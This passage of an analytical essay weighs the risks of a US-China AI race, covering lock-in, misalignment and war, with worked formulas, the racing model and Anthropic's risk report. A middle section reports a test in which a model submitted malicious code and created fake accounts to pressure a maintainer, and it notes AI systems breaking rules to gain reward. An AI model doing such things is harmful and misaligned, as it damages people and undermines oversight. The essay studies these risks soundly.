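The two governments have nevertheless kept talking. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that at the September summit they set up regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. He adds that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House wrote that both sides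 had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's version of the agreement says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

After the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions preventing AI's security risks and keeping AI under human control but not this agreement, so the agreement offers little reassurance.

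None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. A hotline could still stop an accident from turning into a war, and regular talks let each side explain measures that would otherwise look hostile. These steps slightly ease the second of Jervis's conditions but do not change the first.

### Who created the idea of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American companies, officials and commentators largely created the story of a race to superintelligence. He finds little evidence that China was in such a race, and he fears that the story could start a real one. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners and makes cooperation harder.

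The United States has made this kind of mistake before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a few. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and over the next decade the Soviet Union built enough to overtake it.

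Defenders of the race story reply that China would compete whatever Americans said, because it wants wealth and military strength and can see for itself that AI matters to both. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main American chip controls, and its 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Zhou Li writes that every major country now regards AI as a key field in which to take the lead.

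Even the 2017 plan was partly a reaction, though. Chinese officials drew it up after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol and the White House had published its own AI strategy. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victory was a "Sputnik moment" for China. An American achievement prompted the plan, rather than American talk about a race, so US officials would not have prevented it by avoiding such talk.

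Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they are often describing different contests. China would compete for markets, scientific prestige and better weapons in any case, as it does in electric cars and jet engines. But its handling of American chips suggests that it has not yet committed to a race for decisive advantage. American rhetoric has the most influence over this second contest, because Chinese leaders who don't expect superintelligence to decide the future could be persuaded by American officials who say it will.

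## Weighing lock-in risk against misalignment and war

If American officials can talk Beijing into a race, their effort to stay ahead may create new dangers while it reduces the danger of lock-in. The seventh premise is that the effort removes more risk than it adds. A simple rule tests this. A lead is worth pursuing if:

r × b > m + w

- b is the reduction in the risk that an autocracy or anyone else imposes lasting rule on the world, from the earlier formula.
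- r is how bad that lock-in would be compared with extinction. At 1 the two are equally bad.
- m is how much the pursuit of a lead adds to the risk of extinction from misaligned AI.
- w is how much it adds to the risk from war.

Not every war or loss of control over AI would kill everyone, so less severe disasters get less weight. If a nuclear war were a quarter as bad as extinction, a policy that raised the chance of such a war by 2 percentage points would add 0.5 points to w.

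The table shows how much added risk the rule allows. The first row uses the moderate illustration but lowers the chance that winning is decisive from 30 percent to 7 percent.

| Illustration | b | Added risk allowed if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, with winning rarely decisive | 0.4 points | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 1.8 points | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Alarmed | 20 points | 4 | 10 | 20 |

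Two people who agree on how dangerous racing is can still disagree about whether to race. A policy that raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point would fail the test in the moderate case with r at 0.5, while a policy that raised it by nine points would pass in the alarmed case.

The rule leaves out repression that stays within an autocracy's borders. Anyone who thinks a democratic lead would free the Chinese people can add that benefit to the left side, though a lead of a year or two would mostly delay the new forms of repression.

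### How bad would permanent tyranny be?

One way to choose r is to imagine a bet. Someone who sets r at 0.5 would be indifferent between certain lock-in and a coin toss that leads to either extinction or a free future.

Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, would have set r close to zero. Katzke and Futerman quote him on the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Nazi rule, however, might have ended. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put r above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a position between them in *The Precipice* (2020). He counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because either would destroy most of humanity's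 potential.

Much of this disagreement is about whose lives to count. More than a billion people live under the CCP today, and few of them would rather be dead, so r should be low for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, r depends on how much the regime would prevent. A world government might preserve most of the future's value if it only stopped other countries from building dangerous weapons, but it might destroy nearly all of that value if it kept everyone's beliefs from changing.

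The expected harm of lock-in is its probability multiplied by its severity, and both must describe the same kind of lock-in. China's known aims make limited world rule more plausible than extensive world rule, but limited rule would also be less bad. An advocate who multiplies the probability of limited rule by the severity of extensive rule exaggerates the benefit of a democratic lead.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a high r affects a government's choice. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back leaves a 20 percent chance that China builds it. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction (r = 1) will go ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. If r is only 0.4 and China would keep control of its AI, the 20 percent chance of domination is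 as bad as an 8 percent chance of extinction, so the government should hold back.

The officials making this choice might lose their jobs or their lives in a defeat, so they may set r higher than most citizens would. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Carlsmith takes the risk of extinction very seriously, but thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that preventing extinction may conflict with preventing permanent authoritarianism. He doubts that anyone can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarianism.

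### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can make AI more dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

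Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams and works much like r. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

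s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take every precaution once µ, the spread in their skill, is at least e × n, their enmity multiplied by the number of teams. They take fewer precautions when there are more teams, when they dislike each other more, or when µ is low. When teams differ little in skill, cutting corners is a good way to win.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

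s = Δ ÷ e

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Range of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Adding three more teams to the first case raises the 50 percent to 80 percent. Teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about each other, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

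The formula for the leader supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead leaves room for caution. Under the same formula, halving the enmity would make the leader as safe as doubling its lead. If a government doubled its lead but also convinced everyone that defeat would be twice as bad, it would be no safer.

The percentages mean little outside the model, in which a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. The model also assumes that teams know how dangerous their AI is and that a leader takes every precaution it can without losing its lead. Real developers may disagree about what is safe, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious one may then decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would make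 that mistake. They add that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that secrecy hinders public debate about the risks.

Tegmark's "suicide race" is worse than any case in the table, because even the most careful winner would lose control, so it would hardly matter which country won. The benefit of a lead would also shrink, since a dictator who loses control of his AI can't use it to rule the world. If an autocratic winner had a 60 percent chance of losing control, for example, b in the moderate case would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.7.

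### How well developers can rule out misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that is present in all situations. If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its case depends heavily on the misalignment being absent. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes or dangerous abilities appearing suddenly in larger models.

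Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

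Models' limited ability is a poor long-term reason for confidence, since the purpose of a race is to remove that limit. That reason may already be weakening. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

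AI systems have also already misbehaved. Rendall and colleagues cite several incidents from 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get what their training rewards. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test and reported no resulting harm.

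In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This figure isn't a probability of extinction, since an AI could seek power without getting it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist.

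The rule needs only the change in this risk that racing causes:

m = risk without a race × proportional increase from racing

The moderate case allows racing to add at most 0.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. That is a 9 percent relative increase if the risk without a race is 10 percent, but almost a doubling if it is 1 percent. Nobody can currently show which baseline is closer to the truth, so advocates cannot just assume that m is small.

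### Could a lead make AI safer?

m could also be negative, because a lead may give a careful developer time to be careful, or keep a careless one from getting there first. Let h be the risk that haste adds, or removes if the leader uses its spare time well. Let pC and pA be the chances of catastrophe if a Chinese or an American developer is first. Then:

m = h − q × (pC − pA)

As before, q is how much the policy lowers China's chance of being first. If q is 0.2 and a Chinese developer would be 10 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the second term lowers the risk by 2 points. That is more than twice the 0.9 points gained from preventing lock-in in the moderate case. For anyone who believes the safety gap is that large, safety is a better reason than democracy to want an American lead.

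The evidence for such a gap is thin. Anthropic found that 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published safety evaluations, but it competes with those companies, and the others may test their models without publishing the results. METR's review of Anthropic also shows that a company can publish a great deal and still be unable to rule out misalignment. Still, outsiders can find mistakes in published tests, and they have little reason to trust a company that has published nothing.

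The political scientist Victor Shih argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China would be *more* careful, because a party determined to keep power has reason to fear any technology it can't stop. He cited a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology policy, said that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih thinks the party worries that someone, even one of its own members, could use AI to take its power. He is "all but certain" that at least one person at DeepSeek can shut its systems down, since every major Chinese internet company has people with that job.

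But their main purpose is to protect the party from subversive content. When Patel asked what would make them act, Shih's first example was an AI that produced material related to Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. A misaligned AI that hid its aims and praised the party would give them no reason to act. Shih also expects Beijing to put a lot of money into AI and to help DeepSeek get chips.

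Authoritarian governments also tend to punish people who report problems. By 1983, Soviet scientists knew about a flaw in the control rods of Chernobyl's type of reactor, but nobody properly warned the plant's operators, and the flaw contributed to the 1986 explosion. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. So although China might be quicker than the United States to stop an AI that its leaders knew was dangerous, its leaders might take longer to learn of the danger.

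These considerations could make pC − pA positive or negative. If Chinese developers were 5 points less likely than American ones to cause a catastrophe, an American lead with q at 0.2 would add 1 point to m, which alone would fail the test in the moderate case.

### The cost of safety rules

American opponents of safety rules often say that the rules would let China take the lead. An Astral Codex Ten post estimates the cost of the main proposals of 2025, which would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that did similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Even $25 million per company would be at most a thousandth of the post's estimate for training GPT-6, which was $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies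 suggested a figure ten times higher, 1 percent of training costs, to allow for staff, complexity and delay. Independent audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent.

If the leader spent 2 percent more on each training run, a tenfold advantage in compute would fall to 9.8-fold. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, that would shorten its lead by about a week. Selling China advanced chips would shorten the lead far more.

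In the earlier model of surprises, with a four-month lead and a typical surprise of six months, losing that week raises China's chance of being first by about 1.2 percentage points. Under the break-even rule, with r at 0.5 and the other values from the moderate case, this is as bad as adding a 1-in-1,800 chance of extinction. Safety rules that lower the risk of catastrophe by more than that are worth the lost time.

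Some safety rules might not shorten the lead. A California law that the post discusses requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft, and those protections also keep out Chinese spies. Tracking the location of chips would help catch smugglers. A small rule now could also prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, admits that his estimate might be ten times too low. Even at ten times the estimate, or 10 percent of training costs, the delay is only about a month. The estimate therefore undermines the claim that the United States must abandon ordinary precautions to stay ahead, though it doesn't cover a pause or a ban on releasing a model.

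### Preventive attack and Taiwan

The country that is behind in AI could start a war by attacking before it is too late. A speaker on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a Chinese leader who expects an American project to make the United States dominant forever and decides to "take the chances to annihilate them".

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Hacking or bombing data centres might not end a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. There is also some precedent for restraint, since American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but the United States let China test its first bomb in 1964. But the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear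 war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

A rough estimate of this part of w multiplies three numbers:

w = added chance of an attack × chance it becomes a large nuclear war × how bad that war is compared with extinction

If a race made an attack 10 percentage points more likely, and an attack had a 20 percent chance of escalating into a war a quarter as bad as extinction, w would be 0.5 points, more than half of what the moderate case allows. These inputs are guesses, but they show that an unlikely war can still matter a great deal when the benefit is only a point or two.

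Taiwan is a more plausible starting point for a war than a raid on American data centres. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of the best American-designed ones, and Beijing already claims the island. China could slow American AI by blockading Taiwan, without attacking American territory. Export controls may make a blockade more tempting, because China has less to lose from the destruction of factories that can't legally sell it their best chips. A race would also make Washington more determined to defend the island. Building more chip factories elsewhere would give both sides less reason to fight over Taiwan's, but might also make the United States less willing to protect Taiwan's people.

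War could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that secret hacking could disable a government's forces without its knowledge. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any country from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Rivals might start with spies who tamper with the training, then hack the data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

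If it worked, neither side could turn a lead into a decisive advantage, and b would be close to zero. Democracies could stop an autocracy from dominating them without being first, by threatening to disable its project. They would still need good intelligence about China's data centres and reliable ways to disrupt them.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticise the proposal and question how far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. One obvious difference is timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that nobody can miss, whereas a saboteur has to act first, based on uncertain information about how far a hidden project has got. The punishment is also much milder. A government that loses a training run may lose a few months, so it has less reason to hold back than one that would lose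 its cities. It could also spread the work over many sites.

Rendall and colleagues cite another RAND paper, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, to support their doubt that either power would attack. If they are right, w is lower, but the threat of sabotage is also a less reliable defence against an autocracy that is about to win. Advocates of a lead can't assume both that China would be too frightened to attack an American project and that the United States could easily stop a Chinese one.

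### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman call their argument against racing the "Manhattan Trap", because the belief that being first is decisive motivates the race and also makes it more dangerous. They see only three ways for the United States to build a decisive superintelligence without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't understand what is at stake. In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
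- It hides the project. This would be very hard, because rivals could notice the electricity, chips and researchers it needs.
- Its rivals think they can win. The race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

This list leaves out a rival that understands the danger but is too afraid of nuclear retaliation to attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a rival might gamble on a limited attack, using hacking or conventional weapons, if it thought the alternative was permanent defeat. They point to a war game about a race to superintelligence in which players who fell behind regularly started military conflicts. The game suggests that this reasoning comes naturally to people, but because players risk nothing real, it doesn't show that governments would act the same way.

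If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, China can keep up, and the United States will have taken the risks of a race without gaining much of a lead. Preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack. Extreme security would probably also concentrate the work in one place, where a single strike could destroy more of it.

The break-even rule shows how far the trap reaches. In the formula for b, the benefit is proportional to d, the chance that winning is decisive. Suppose that m and w are proportional to it as well, because the race is dangerous only if AI is powerful enough to be decisive. Then d appears on both sides and cancels out:

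r × q × s × (uA − uD) > added risk of catastrophe if winning is decisive

With the moderate values and r at 0.5, the left side is 3 percentage points. Racing would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 3 points of risk in a world where winning is decisive, and arguing that AI will be more powerful than sceptics think would not strengthen the case for racing.

Some of the danger doesn't depend on d. Governments might fight over an advantage that doesn't exist, and a misaligned AI could kill a great many people without being able to defeat every army. A low d therefore removes most of the benefit of racing but leaves part of the danger. A high d could still favour racing if the danger grew more slowly with d than the benefit did, but advocates of racing would have to show that it does.

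Katzke and Futerman make this argument against a crash programme to build superintelligence. They write that the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without one.

### Which ways of pursuing a lead pass the test?

The rule gives different answers for different policies. The table again uses invented numbers, with r at 0.5 and the moderate values for everything not shown. It assumes that a Chinese winner would be 5 percentage points more likely than an American one to cause a catastrophe.

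| Policy | q | Benefit (r × b) | m | w | Added risk (m + w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme that China can copy | 0.02 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Tighter chip controls | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Better protection against theft | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.25 | +0.1 | −0.15 |

The crash programme fails badly because it rushes developers without gaining much of a lead. Chip controls and better security don't force American developers to hurry, and in this illustration they reduce total risk even before counting the benefit of preventing lock-in.

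Whether chip controls pass depends on how safe Chinese developers are assumed to be. If they were as safe as American developers, the controls would add 0.3 points of risk for a benefit of 0.45 and still pass. If they were 5 points safer, the controls would add 0.8 points of risk and fail. Protection against theft would also fail, by a smaller margin. American companies could also waste the safety benefit of either policy by using the extra time to race one another.

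Rendall and colleagues would put safety first. They want the United States to work on it both alone and with other countries and to avoid provoking a race, which they think could end in war, a loss of control or a rival overtaking the United States. They are less confident about a ban on superintelligence, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it with ordinary hardware. They think governments may have more success steering AI towards uses that help defenders.

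### What restraint would give up

Carlsmith warns that slowing down also carries a risk. It may let authoritarian countries gain ground, and they could then use AI to gain outsized and perhaps permanent power. Democracies might regulate their companies while autocracies did not, or an international agreement might give lagging countries time to catch up.

Running the rule in reverse gives an estimate of the risk a pause would add. Suppose the United States had a four-month lead and paused alone for six months, and its discoveries leaked. China would end up about a month ahead. In the model of surprises, China's chance of being first would rise by about 16 percentage points, allowing for an even chance that it isn't seriously trying. With the moderate values, the added lock-in risk would be as bad as 0.7 points of extinction risk. If Chinese developers were also 5 points more likely to cause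 a catastrophe, the total would be about 1.5 points, and the pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from American AI by more than that. If American companies kept their discoveries secret, the pause would need to remove only about 0.6 points, so better security would make a pause much easier to justify.

An agreement that slowed both countries could avoid most of this loss, but Carlsmith sees a problem when the parties eventually want to resume development, because somebody will have to judge whether the next step is safe. Within one country, a regulator can study a company's secret methods and keep them from its competitors. An international body would probably employ Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect its secrets to reach the other. Those secrets could then help any project that had escaped detection under the agreement. The leading country might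 have to give up its advantage in algorithms to get permission to continue.

Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition of countries could use its control over chips to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He worries about how much power the enforcers would have, especially if one country or alliance used military dominance to make the others comply. But he wants governments to start preparing now so that they can slow AI development if the evidence of danger gets stronger.
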